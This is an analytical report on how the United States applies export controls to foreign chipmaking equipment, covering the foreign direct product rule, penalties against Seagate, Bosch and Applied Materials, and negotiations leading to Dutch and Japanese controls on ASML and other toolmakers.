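BIS then applied the same method to whole countries. On 24 February 2022, less than a day after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, it announced two rules for Russia and Belarus, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. One covered a broad range of foreign goods made with American technology and going to either country. The other was stricter and covered all such goods, even ordinary ones, going to listed military buyers. BIS exempted allies that imposed similar controls.

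The October 2022 restrictions on China added two foreign direct product rules, one for advanced computing chips and one for goods going into Chinese supercomputers. BIS also widened an older rule to cover Chinese organisations marked with Footnote 4, which it accused of involvement in advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. The chip rule stopped Nvidia's foreign competitors from having TSMC make equivalent processors for Chinese buyers. But none of the rules covered chipmaking machines, so Tokyo Electron was free to take over sales that American toolmakers could no longer make.

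### Why BIS counted the chips inside a machine

The approach that worked on TSMC would not have worked as well on toolmakers. A chip factory can't avoid American production equipment, because American firms are so strong in etching, deposition and inspection. But workers in a factory that assembles etchers bolt together chambers, pumps and cables, and they don't need a Lam etcher for that. A Japanese or Dutch company might run such a factory without any equipment that counts as a product of the specified American technology.

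Its machines do contain chips, though. A modern etcher uses them to regulate temperature and gas flow, move wafers, read sensors and run the operator's screen. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which created the two equipment rules, says they cover machines with essential components, such as chips, that no one could produce without American technology, software or tools. The rules are worded more broadly than this explanation, since they set no minimum value for the chip and do not require it to do anything important in the machine.

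The legal connection to the United States can be remote. An American company designs an inspection machine, a Taiwanese factory uses that machine while making a controller chip, and a Japanese company puts the chip in an etcher. BIS then claims jurisdiction over the etcher, even if the chip cost a few dollars and the etcher millions.

To stay outside the rules, a toolmaker would have to buy chips from a supplier that uses no equipment based on the specified American technology at any stage. BIS counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of making a chip, so chips from an entirely Japanese production line could still bring a machine under the rules because of the tester used at the end. A large etcher may contain chips from dozens of suppliers, each with its own subcontractors. Almost any modern machine on the two lists is therefore likely to meet this part of the test.

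BIS also publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that an exporter has to resolve before going ahead with a sale, and added eight in December 2024. Under Red Flag 26, an exporter should presume that a foreign-made machine on the relevant lists meets the product part of the test if it contains at least one chip. To rebut that presumption, the exporter has to trace how all the machine's chips were made. BIS doesn't have to show where a particular chip came from before the warning applies.

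This clause is so broad that nearly every machine may qualify because of its chips, which makes the other limits more important. The machine must also be on one of the two lists and going to a covered buyer. When the rules came out, relatively few companies had Footnote 5 status. BIS gave it to nine of the 140 organisations it added to the Entity List that day and to seven that were already on it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Exporters had until 31 December 2024 to comply with the two equipment rules.

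The December changes also affect machines that a factory already owns. Some equipment needs a software key to run, and the manufacturer may have to renew that key periodically. BIS specified that a key is subject to the same controls as the machine it unlocks. If BIS adds a factory to the Entity List after delivery, the new licence requirement can apply to the next key, even though the first one needed no licence.

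### Changes in 2025 and 2026

A BIS table from 17 December 2024 shows the Footnote 5 rule applying only to sales that involve marked companies. By April 2026, BIS had extended both the rule and the matching zero threshold to cover unmarked factories in China and other embargoed countries that produced advanced processors or DRAM. A Chinese chipmaker can therefore no longer avoid the rule by moving advanced production to a new subsidiary that BIS has not yet listed, as long as the exporter knows what the factory makes.

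In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions, including the Footnote 5 rule, to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones, but that November it suspended the change for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of a Footnote 5 company does not get Footnote 5 status just because of who owns it.

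In January 2025, BIS also extended the advanced-chip rule from a set of countries to the whole world and created a separate rule for AI model weights, the numbers that a trained model runs on. Both changes came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide scope for advanced chips but removed the Control List entry for model weights, so the model-weights rule no longer covers anything. None of the main changes the law firm describes concerns chipmaking equipment.

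### An example: a Japanese etcher with a Taiwanese chip

Suppose a Japanese company designs and builds an etcher. It uses no American parts, software or blueprints, and its factory has no equipment based on American technology. But the etcher contains one controller chip, which a Taiwanese factory made on American equipment.

An etcher built in Japan can meet the product part of the foreign direct product test because of a Taiwanese chip inside it, even if neither the etcher nor the factory that built it is a direct product of American technology. The de minimis rule doesn't apply, because the chip is not of American origin. But the Taiwanese factory used equipment that is a product of American technology. The etcher meets the product part of the test if that technology is of a type the rules specify, as technology for making chip equipment usually is.

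The company first sells the etcher to a Footnote 5 factory in China. US rules cover that sale whichever list the machine is on. The country-wide rule applies if it is one of the advanced etchers on the short list, and the Footnote 5 rule applies if it is an older, general-purpose model on the long list.

If the company sells an identical etcher to a Chinese factory that is not on the Entity List, the answer depends on the type of etcher and on what the factory makes.

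| | Footnote 5 factory | Unlisted factory making advanced processors or DRAM | Unlisted factory making only older chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced etcher on the short list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose etcher on the long list | Yes | Yes, if the exporter has knowledge of this | No |

If the unlisted factory in the last column later resold its general-purpose etcher to a Footnote 5 factory, the answer would change to yes. The EAR covers transfers within a foreign country as well as shipments across borders, and the resale would involve a covered buyer.

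If the controller chip came from Arizona instead, the results in the table would be the same, as long as the chip was of a type on the Control List. BIS would then rely on the zero de minimis threshold. The result for a covered buyer would change only if the Japanese company used a chip made, tested and packaged without the specified American technology and had good enough evidence to resolve Red Flag 26.

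### Why a foreign company would obey

BIS can write a rule that covers a machine in Japan, but American officials can't walk into a Japanese factory and seize the machine. The EAR says that BIS will act with due care in another country and, as far as possible, follow local law. The rule works mainly because large foreign companies have a lot to lose in the United States.

BIS can fine a foreign company up to twice the value of an illegal sale, even if the company misunderstood the rule. Deliberate violations are crimes, and *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026), an article on prosecutions under the foreign direct product rule, gives the maximum penalties as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A company with American subsidiaries, bank accounts or staff can't easily ignore these penalties. Under the EAR, complying with foreign law does not excuse a company from complying with US law.

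Losing access to American suppliers can be much worse than a fine. In April 2018 BIS issued a denial order against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken the terms of an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. The order cut the company off from everything subject to the EAR, and within weeks ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. It recovered only after agreeing to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. BIS can also restrict a company's access to items subject to the EAR by adding it to the Entity List.

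The United States seems unlikely to cut ASML off from American parts. ASML needs those parts to build EUV machines, and Intel, TSMC and Samsung need the machines to make the chips that American companies buy, so a cutoff would quickly damage the American chip supply. A fine would not, so it is the more believable threat against a supplier that the United States can't replace. Tokyo Electron is in a similar position because it dominates the market for coating and developing machines.

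The largest fine under the foreign direct product rule was against an American company. In April 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7 million drives worth about $1.1 billion. Seagate's only two competitors had stopped supplying Huawei when the August 2020 rule took effect, but Seagate continued and became Huawei's sole source of hard drives. BIS found that Seagate had considered only the last stage of its production process, when the rule required it to consider every stage.

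The Bosch case shows how far back in a chain of production BIS will look for American technology. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of the company's German subsidiaries sold Huawei about $72.4 million worth of sensors and car software, according to BIS (2026). The goods were ordinary enough not to be on the Control List. 凤凰网科技's *违规向华为出口，博世被美国罚款3618万美元* (2026) reports that, for nine of the 11 sensor models, the connection to the United States was a machine used to make the chip inside, which a company outside the United States had built with American technology. The other two models contained chips that a contract manufacturer had made on equipment based on American technology.

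Bosch could have caught the error in June 2023, when a potential manufacturing partner told one of the subsidiaries that it could not supply Huawei without BIS's permission and pointed to the Seagate fine. Bosch's compliance officer decided that this was the partner's own policy. The company had only two people working on US export compliance at the time, and American prosecutors called its trade compliance staff "ill-equipped" to give accurate advice on the rule, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Bosch Becomes First Company to Receive DOJ Declination* reports. Bosch eventually disclosed the sales itself. In June 2026 it agreed to pay BIS $36.2 million and give up $11.4 million in profit, though 张 notes that Bosch may be able to offset part of one payment against the other. The Justice Department did not prosecute, and Bosch promised to expand its compliance team to 68 people.

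In the most directly relevant recent case for chipmaking equipment, Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for sending ion implanters, which bombard silicon with charged atoms, to SMIC through South Korea without the required licences. BIS did not need the foreign direct product rule, because the machines came from the United States and Applied's Korean subsidiary had only finished assembling them.

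| Company | Buyer | Value of sales | BIS penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | Huawei | about $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | SMIC | about $126 million | about $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch (2026) | Huawei | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |

Whether these fines are large enough to deter violations depends on how likely a company thinks it is to be caught. Bosch made $11.4 million from the sales. A company that cared only about money, and expected to lose that profit and pay another $36.2 million if caught, would still profit on average if the chance of being caught was below 24 per cent. If Bosch can offset the whole $11.4 million, that threshold rises to 32 per cent. At Applied's rate, twice the value of the sales, the threshold would be about 13 per cent for a company with a 30 per cent profit margin that also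 had to give up its profit. These calculations leave out legal costs, prosecution and the loss of American suppliers, all of which would make cheating less attractive.

BIS may have trouble keeping the chance of detection that high for sales between two foreign countries. It learned about Bosch's sales from Bosch. Other companies in the supply chain can give BIS some help, since a manufacturer that fears a fine has a reason to question its customers, as Bosch's potential partner did. BIS also offers a standard certificate that suppliers can use to warn buyers that a product may be subject to the EAR. Such help from companies makes the rule considerably more effective than one would expect from the number of American inspectors, at least among companies that want to stay on good terms with the United States.

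Penalties are rising, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), while the government has cut back on training companies to comply. Bosch's mistake suggests this is a bad combination for a rule so easy to misread. None of the three penalties in the table fell on a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if BIS tried to punish one for a sale its own government had allowed.

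## Choosing between asking allied governments and compelling them

Fining Tokyo Electron for a sale that Japan had allowed would anger a government whose help BIS needs. Japanese officials can inspect Japanese factories and demand records from exporters, while BIS has no power to do either in Japan. American officials have therefore put much more effort into persuading allied governments than into punishing their companies. Between 2018 and 2024 they tried four approaches, sometimes more than one at a time.

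| Approach | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the ally to refuse the sale | The ally enforces the ban under its own law | The ally can refuse or delay |
| Restrict American firms first, then ask | It takes effect at once and shows that the United States will bear costs too | American firms can lose orders to foreign rivals until the ally agrees |
| Threaten to apply US rules to the ally's firms | It may get results without a new rule | It causes resentment, and loses force if the United States backs down |
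| Apply US rules but exempt allies with matching controls | The ally can recover control of its own exports by acting itself | Any exemption that is too generous leaves a gap |

### Asking the Dutch to stop an EUV sale, 2018 to 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine to see whether its American content exceeded the 25 per cent de minimis threshold. One of Reuters' sources said the content did not exceed it, so the department couldn't require a licence.

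The administration then turned to persuasion, and American officials held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. Defence officials from the two countries met several times to discuss the security risks. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited the Netherlands and urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where he received a classified intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired ASML's technology. The Dutch normally consider a renewal within eight weeks, but those weeks passed without a new licence.

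The Dutch government could agree fairly easily. EUV technology was already on the Wassenaar control list, as the trade journal WorldECR (2020) reports, and ASML already needed a Dutch licence to export it. The government could leave the new application unanswered without passing a law or announcing a policy, although China was lobbying for approval. ASML still expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020 because it could keep shipping older machines.

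Even so, the American campaign surprised the Dutch, according to an observer quoted by The Wire China. European governments had worried much more about Chinese companies buying European ones than about exports. By November 2019 the Commerce Department was also considering a lower de minimis threshold in some cases, which might have allowed it to block the sale if the Dutch had changed their minds.

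### Acting alone in October 2022

The Biden administration wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of many more machines, including ones that their companies were selling to China in large numbers. *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2023) reports that American officials had been pressing both governments well before October 2022. On 7 October the United States imposed its own restrictions without them.

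CSIS describes this as a major diplomatic gamble and gives two reasons for it. Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling equipment, and waiting for an agreement would have let them buy more. The administration also wanted to show allies that it would bear the same kinds of costs it was asking them to bear. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, made the second point publicly three weeks later at an event held by CNAS, a Washington think tank (*A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). He said allies had kept telling the Americans to have "skin in the game" and called the new rules a down payment.

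Estevez also admitted that stopping an American firm from shipping something available everywhere would achieve nothing. He argued that this didn't apply to the 11 or so types of advanced machine on the new list, because only American companies made them. ASML or Tokyo Electron might eventually develop their own versions, but he expected a deal with their governments before then.

This answer was reasonable for those 11 types, but it did not cover the general-purpose etching and deposition machines that American firms could no longer sell to advanced Chinese fabs. Tokyo Electron already made competing machines and could take the orders immediately. The United States had put Applied Materials, Lam and KLA in roughly the position of the country in the earlier example that withholds etchers on its own.

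American toolmakers indicated they could lose billions of dollars in sales, while ASML and Tokyo Electron expected a smaller effect, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat*. Bloomberg's *ASML Sees ‘Fairly Limited’ Impact From Latest US Curbs on China* (2022) reports that ASML's chief financial officer said the direct impact would be "fairly limited" because ASML was a European company whose machines contained little American technology.

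The foreign direct product rules of October 2022 did not cover chipmaking machines, so allied suppliers could keep selling them to China until their own governments acted. Japan did not start licensing the equipment until July 2023, more than nine months after the American ban, and ASML could ship some advanced immersion DUV machines under existing licences until January 2024.

The United States justified its rules on grounds that other governments could also use. The rules, published in the Federal Register (2022), cite China's military modernisation, its development of weapons of mass destruction and its human rights abuses. CSIS points out that citing weapons of mass destruction matters legally, because many export control powers, both American and foreign, can be used only to stop the spread of such weapons.

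### The January 2023 understanding

President Biden met Rutte and the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, separately in January 2023. On 27 January, 16 weeks after the American rules, officials from the three countries concluded their talks in Washington. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reports that the Dutch agreed to stop ASML from selling China at least some immersion DUV machines, and that Japan agreed to set similar limits on Nikon. Sources told CSIS that the three governments had also agreed to prevent companies from selling China substitutes for the restricted American equipment. Some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because some details remained unsettled.

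The most valuable thing the Dutch and Japanese got in return was probably the promise that the other countries would restrict sales to China too. An analyst quoted by Swanson said both governments feared that foreign competitors would replace their companies in China, a fear American toolmakers shared. In December 2022 the United States had also put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List. This made it harder for the company to get foreign parts, and so to take business that ASML and Nikon gave up. CSIS thinks the listing probably helped win Dutch and Japanese support.

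The allies also kept control over how they presented the policy. Each would write its own measures instead of copying the American ones, and the three governments would not announce the deal. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), a person familiar with the talks said the two allies feared Chinese retaliation. Fortune (2023) reports that the White House spokesman John Kirby would not tell reporters whether there was a deal. Rutte said that if anything came of the talks, it might not be very visible. Silicon UK's *US Official Confirms Japan, Netherlands Joined US China Chip Sanctions* reports that an American official acknowledged the agreement soon afterwards but did not disclose its terms.

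It is less clear whether the United States threatened anyone. The Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips (2023) argued in March 2023 that Dutch resistance had been futile because the foreign direct product rule was "dangling over the talks". GZERO Media (2023) noted that the United States could threaten both countries, since nearly every advanced product depends on some American technology. Both are commentators' inferences about what the United States could do, and neither describes an actual threat. GZERO also wrote that both governments broadly agreed with Washington that China was a security threat. If so, the United States may have needed to do little more than reassure each ally that the other would also restrict exports.

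### Taking over ASML's licences, 2023 to 2024

The Dutch rule of June 2023 covered ASML's newer immersion DUV machines but left out two older models, the 1970i and 1980i. When the Dutch announced their rule, reports said that the United States was preparing its own restrictions on one of them (Bits&Chips, 2023).

The Commerce Department had found too little American content in an EUV machine to claim jurisdiction over it. In October 2023, a zero de minimis threshold, under which any American content is enough, let the department claim jurisdiction over a much less advanced machine. Some accounts, including one by the news site Domino Theory, credit the foreign direct product rule, but ASML's statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*, cites the de minimis provision.

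The US controls had an exception for machines that the exporting country controlled itself. The Dutch government used it in September 2024 by requiring its own licences for exports of the 1970i and 1980i, and ASML then began applying to The Hague instead of Washington.

The Dutch gave up fairly little with this concession. The United States already restricted the sales, so ASML said the change would not affect its business. Domino Theory adds that ASML no longer had to navigate two licensing systems, and that the Dutch government gained some room to make its own decisions. Members of the Dutch parliament had complained that the American rules undermined their country's autonomy. Requiring a Dutch licence partly addressed that complaint and kept a control that the United States wanted.

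American officials also approached ASML directly. In late 2023 the company held licences to ship three advanced DUV machines to China before new Dutch restrictions took effect in January. It cancelled some shipments after the officials asked it to, according to Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A direct request is quick and needs no new rule. But it means asking a company to give up sales its own government has approved, which other governments may resent even if the company agrees.

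### The threat over servicing, 2024

Fortune (2024) reports that by April 2024 the United States was asking the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took effect. The Dutch resisted. China accounted for 49 per cent of ASML's sales at the time, according to Domino Theory. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also argued that if the company stopped servicing its machines, it would no longer know where they were or what Chinese customers were using them for.

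That summer, several news reports said that the United States was threatening to apply the foreign direct product rule to allied equipment. Investors took the threat seriously, and ASML lost $43 billion in market value in a day. Shares in American companies also fell, with Applied Materials down 7.8 per cent and the chip designer AMD down more than 10 per cent, according to the think tank CEPA. Officials then suggested that they would exempt the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea from any new rule.

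The threat also had a legal weakness, because the United States might not have been able to use the rule to stop service visits by ASML's engineers. A foreign direct product rule covers goods, software and technology, but Domino Theory notes that the existing rules did not explicitly cover servicing after a sale. The separate licence requirement for American citizens did not apply to ASML's Dutch and Chinese engineers.

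In September 2024 the Dutch government clarified that its controls covered spare parts and software updates for restricted machines. An American rule could have reached these more easily than any other aspect of servicing. The Dutch may have chosen to control roughly what they expected the United States to restrict anyway, though they may have had other reasons.

### The Russian exemptions of 2022

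BIS had already tried a more formal bargain in its Russia rules of 24 February 2022, which exempted exporters in countries that had committed to "substantially similar" controls under their own laws. The original list of exempt countries did not include South Korea.

South Korean officials flew to Washington and reached an agreement on 3 March. South Korea planned to raise its controls to a similar level, and its trade ministry welcomed the relief for South Korean companies (Lee, *US Includes Korea in FDPR Exemption Countries... Begins Additional Export Controls*, 2022). The exemption took effect on 4 March, eight days after the original rules (BIS, *Addition to the List of Countries Excluded From Certain License Requirements*, 2022). South Korea became the 33rd exempted country, according to JD Supra. BIS accepted South Korea's commitment to adopt controls before the country had finished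 writing them.

The United States also gained from the exemption. BIS's *Commerce Announces the Republic of Korea’s Partnership on Export Controls for Russia* (2022) explains that some countries had built aerospace industries that did not rely on American technology. A foreign direct product rule would miss many of these industries' goods, but a national export ban would cover them. Partner governments could also use their own police and customs officers to enforce the ban.

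If a Japanese company designed a chipmaking etcher without any American technology, even in the chips inside it, the foreign direct product rule could not stop its sale, but a Japanese export ban could. An allied law would therefore protect the controls against design-out, the removal of American technology from a product to escape US rules.

### The exemption of December 2024

When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exporters in 33 countries from most of the new licence requirements. The exempt countries include Japan, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and most other members of the European Union, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Israel or Malaysia. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) still listed the same 33 countries a year later.

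The total matches the Russian list by coincidence, and BIS chose the countries on a different basis. To get on the Russian list, a government had to commit to similar controls. BIS justified the 2024 list by saying that the governments on it belonged to international export control bodies and had the legal authority to control important chipmaking machines. It did not say that they had all used that authority. Greece and Luxembourg are on the list, though neither has a large toolmaker to restrict.

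Countries not on the list face a stricter test than the one South Korea passed in 2022. Under the country-wide rule for the most advanced machines, their exporters can avoid the American requirement if their government has "equivalent" controls. BIS defines "equivalent" to mean that the country has the machine on its control list and reviews licence applications under the same policy as the United States, so a country that lists the machine but routinely approves its sale to China does not qualify.

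South Korea is the only one of the five omitted places that belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so membership alone can't explain why BIS did not exempt it. American officials had suggested that summer that they would. South Korea may have had less reason to adopt matching controls on China than it had to adopt those on Russia in 2022, because South Korean companies own large chip factories in China, and China is a much bigger market for chipmaking equipment than Russia.

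### Which shipments need a licence

The exemption also depends on the type of machine, where it is shipped from and where the seller has its headquarters. A Footnote 5 factory in China might order a machine that is subject to the EAR only because of the Footnote 5 rule or the matching zero de minimis threshold. Whether the exemption covers that machine depends partly on its Control List code, or Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Two of the codes BIS created in December 2024 have different conditions.

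ECCN 3B993 covers machines that help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in making older ones. It now includes the control on ASML's 1970i and 1980i. The law firm Covington describes ECCN 3B994 as a broader category of equipment designed for volume production.

The licence requirements also refer to Country Group A:5, a list in the EAR of close American partners. It includes Japan and South Korea but not Malaysia or Singapore. The table shows whether each seller needs an American licence.

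| Seller and place of shipment | 3B993 | 3B994 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese firm, from Japan | No | No |
| Japanese firm, from Malaysia | Yes | No |
| South Korean firm, from South Korea | Yes, unless South Korea has equivalent controls on the machine | No |
| Singaporean firm, from Singapore | Yes | Yes |

A Japanese firm shipping from Japan needs no American licence for a 3B993 or 3B994 machine, although it may need a Japanese one. For shipments from an A:5 country, BIS requires a licence for 3B993 machines only if the country is missing from the exemption list, and Japan is on both lists. The requirement for 3B994 machines applies only to shipments from outside A:5. If the firm had a Chinese parent company, it would need an American licence for the 3B993 machine.

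A Japanese firm shipping a 3B993 machine from Malaysia needs a licence despite its Japanese headquarters, because Malaysia is outside A:5. This requirement stops a toolmaker from avoiding Japanese export controls by shipping from a factory abroad. The firm does not need a licence for a 3B994 machine, because that requirement applies only if the seller or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a country that is not exempt.

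The wording is less clear if the seller is a subsidiary with its own headquarters in Malaysia. Read literally, the rule would also require a licence for the 3B994 machine, because Malaysia is not an exempted country. BIS probably meant to look at the Japanese parent, since the literal reading would remove much of the benefit of having one. A careful exporter would ask BIS before shipping.

A South Korean firm shipping a 3B993 machine from South Korea needs a licence unless South Korea has equivalent controls on that machine, because South Korea is not on the exemption list. The firm needs no licence to ship a 3B994 machine from South Korea, because the requirement for that machine does not cover shipments from A:5 countries, which include South Korea.

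**Singaporean firm, from Singapore.** Singapore is on neither list, so the firm needs a licence for both machines.

A different part of the rule covers sales from stock inside China. A Japanese company's Chinese subsidiary needs a licence to sell the Footnote 5 factory a 3B993 machine that it was holding for another customer. If the machine was always meant for that factory and was only stored in a warehouse, moving it does not count as a new transfer.

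An American firm that ships a 3B994 machine from the United States to the same factory also needs a licence. Its Japanese or South Korean competitor does not need an American licence, so it can still backfill the order unless its own government prevents it. BIS seems to have anticipated this problem, because it generally reviews applications under the Footnote 5 rule case by case when a foreign machine not subject to the licence requirement does the same job. The Singaporean firm could therefore argue that refusing its licence would only send the order to Japan.

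### Which approach produced which concession

| Allied concession | What the United States had just done | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch refusal to license EUV, 2019 | Asked repeatedly and shared intelligence | The Dutch may have had security concerns of their own |
| January 2023 understanding | Restricted its own firms, then asked | Fear of a wider American rule |
| Dutch licensing of the 1970i and 1980i, September 2024 | Claimed jurisdiction, with an exemption for matching controls | The threat made that summer |
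| Dutch controls on parts and software updates, September 2024 | Asked, then threatened | A natural extension of controls on the machines themselves |

The zero threshold of October 2023 has the clearest link to a change in allied controls. BIS offered to give up jurisdiction over two models if the Dutch controlled them, and 11 months later the Dutch did so. The EUV case is good evidence that asking can work, since the Commerce Department had already looked for a way to compel ASML and failed to find one. But that request concerned one type of machine that no other company could supply, so it is weak evidence of whether a request alone would have stopped sales of etchers.

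Restricting its own companies first probably helped the United States reach an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023. It had pressed both allies before October 2022 without getting the restrictions it wanted, then reached the understanding within four months of issuing its own rules. Those rules were evidence of American commitment, but they also showed how readily the United States would extend its jurisdiction abroad. Either could have persuaded the allies, and the timing is consistent with both.

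The December 2024 exemption is harder to credit with any new concession, because Japan and the Netherlands had already adopted controls and BIS exempted them from the start. The exemption may have rewarded what they had done, or the United States may have wanted to avoid another dispute. South Korea had still not joined the list of exempt countries a year later, although it had taken only eight days to join in the Russian case.

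These judgements are limited by the secrecy of the talks. Reuters could not establish whether President Trump raised the EUV sale with Rutte in person, and the intelligence report that Rutte received remains classified. In January 2025 Rutte's successor, Dick Schoof, said publicly that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). His remark confirms that there was pressure but does not show what American officials offered or threatened. Bits&Chips reports that the second Trump administration has since openly threatened unilateral action.

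The participants also have reasons to describe events selectively. A Dutch minister would rather present a control as a national decision than as a response to a threat, while an American official may want credit for persuading an ally. Some concessions may never appear in a published rule. CSIS notes that the Dutch government could move certain licence applications from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without announcing it. Outsiders might then learn of the change only from a fall in ASML's sales.

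## Writing the controls into Dutch, Japanese and other national law

The January 2023 understanding could not stop any sales until the Dutch and Japanese governments changed their own export rules. Each government had to find a law that let it restrict machines not on the international control lists. It also had to describe the machines precisely enough for exporters to recognise them, decide whether to single out China, and have officials who could judge licence applications.

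The Dutch and Japanese governments used powers they already had, so CSIS concludes that a lack of legal authority can't fully explain why they acted so much later than the United States. They announced their plans in March 2023, but the Japanese rules didn't take effect until July and the Dutch ones until September. Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stockpile equipment. According to customs data that CSIS cites, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

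### The Dutch rules and EU law

The Netherlands controls exports mainly through the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation. Annex I lists goods that need a licence to leave the EU from any member state. The EU had compiled this list from the Wassenaar Arrangement and three similar bodies, and in 2023 the list did not cover the immersion DUV machines that the Dutch had agreed to restrict. But Article 9 lets a member state ban exports of other dual-use goods, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. Dutch law gives this power to the trade minister, so the minister could act without a new law from parliament.

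The minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, signed the first rule on 23 June 2023. It appeared in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). To export a listed machine, a company applies to Dutch customs for a licence and names the destination, the recipient and the final user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the buyer will use the machine. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and later withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy.

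Article 9 requires a public security or human rights reason, so the ministry could not justify the controls by the wish to help an ally alone. It wrote in an explanatory note that the machines make chips that can be crucial to advanced weapons, and that uncontrolled exports have "implications for public security interests, including international peace and stability" (translation by Mayer Brown, 2023).

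### Defining a machine without naming it

The Dutch rule does not mention ASML or any of its models. It picks out immersion DUV machines with two numbers. One is the finest detail the machine can print, which the rule calculates as:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus onto the wafer. In air it can't exceed 1, so the formula gives a machine using 193 nm light a resolution of about 48 nm at best. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which allows a larger aperture. The rule covers 193 nm machines that reach 45 nm or less, which only immersion machines can do.

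The other number is overlay, which measures how accurately the machine lines up a new pattern with one already printed on the same wafer. Multi-patterning requires accurate overlay because the separate patterns have to fit together. The 2023 rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. ASML's 1970i and 1980i are less accurate, so the rule did not cover them.

The rule also covered three kinds of deposition machine, which presumably affected ASM International more than ASML. The government amended the list three times over the next two and a half years. The last column of the table gives the ministry's forecasts, where it made any.

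| In force | Main change to the Dutch list | Licence applications expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Adds immersion DUV machines with overlay of 1.50 nm or less, three kinds of deposition machine, and pellicles (thin covers that protect EUV masks) | 24 at first, then 20 a year |
| 7 September 2024 | Adds immersion DUV machines with overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm | 9 at first, then 5 a year |
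| 1 April 2025 | Adds cleaning, inspection and measuring machines, more deposition machines, speed upgrades for immersion DUV machines, and some lithography software | No figure given |
| 15 November 2025 | Moves the most accurate immersion DUV machines and several other items to the EU list | No additional burden expected |

These are small numbers for a licensing office, though each application may cover a lot of equipment. Dutch licences have a remaining value as well as an expiry date, which suggests one licence can cover several shipments. So the forecasts don't show how many machines the ministry expected ASML to sell.

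### Why The Hague took over the 1970i and 1980i

The September 2024 amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 2 september* (2024), raised the overlay limit to 2.40 nm, which extended the controls to the two older models. Reinette Klever, by then trade minister, said the decision was "for reasons of security" and that technological advances had made exports of these machines riskier. The explanatory note gives the same reasons and does not mention the United States.

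This reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't explain the timing well. SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips made without EUV in 2022, so the Dutch government had similar grounds for concern when it left the two models out in June 2023. The main change since then was the American claim of jurisdiction over some sales of the two models. By requiring its own licence, the government took the decision on each sale back from Washington.

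The Dutch control also covers more sales than the American one it replaced. The United States claimed control over machines intended for advanced chip production, while the Dutch rule requires a licence to export either model outside the EU, whatever the buyer makes. A Chinese fab's order for a 1980i could therefore now need a licence even if the fab makes only older chips. The Dutch government may still approve such a sale, and ASML seems to have expected it to, since the company said the change would not affect its business.

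Adding the two models to the Dutch list also extended the controls to parts and software ASML needs to maintain them. The list covers specially designed parts and accessories for every machine on it, and a separate entry covers software for using the machines. When the government clarified in September of that year that its controls included spare parts and software updates, it could rely on wording that had been in the rule since 2023. That wording does not require a licence for an engineer's visit itself.

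The amendment took effect the day after publication. The ministry said it wanted to avoid significant disadvantages for the industry but did not explain what they were. The short notice also gave Chinese buyers almost no time to stockpile, although the United States had made its claim nearly a year earlier.

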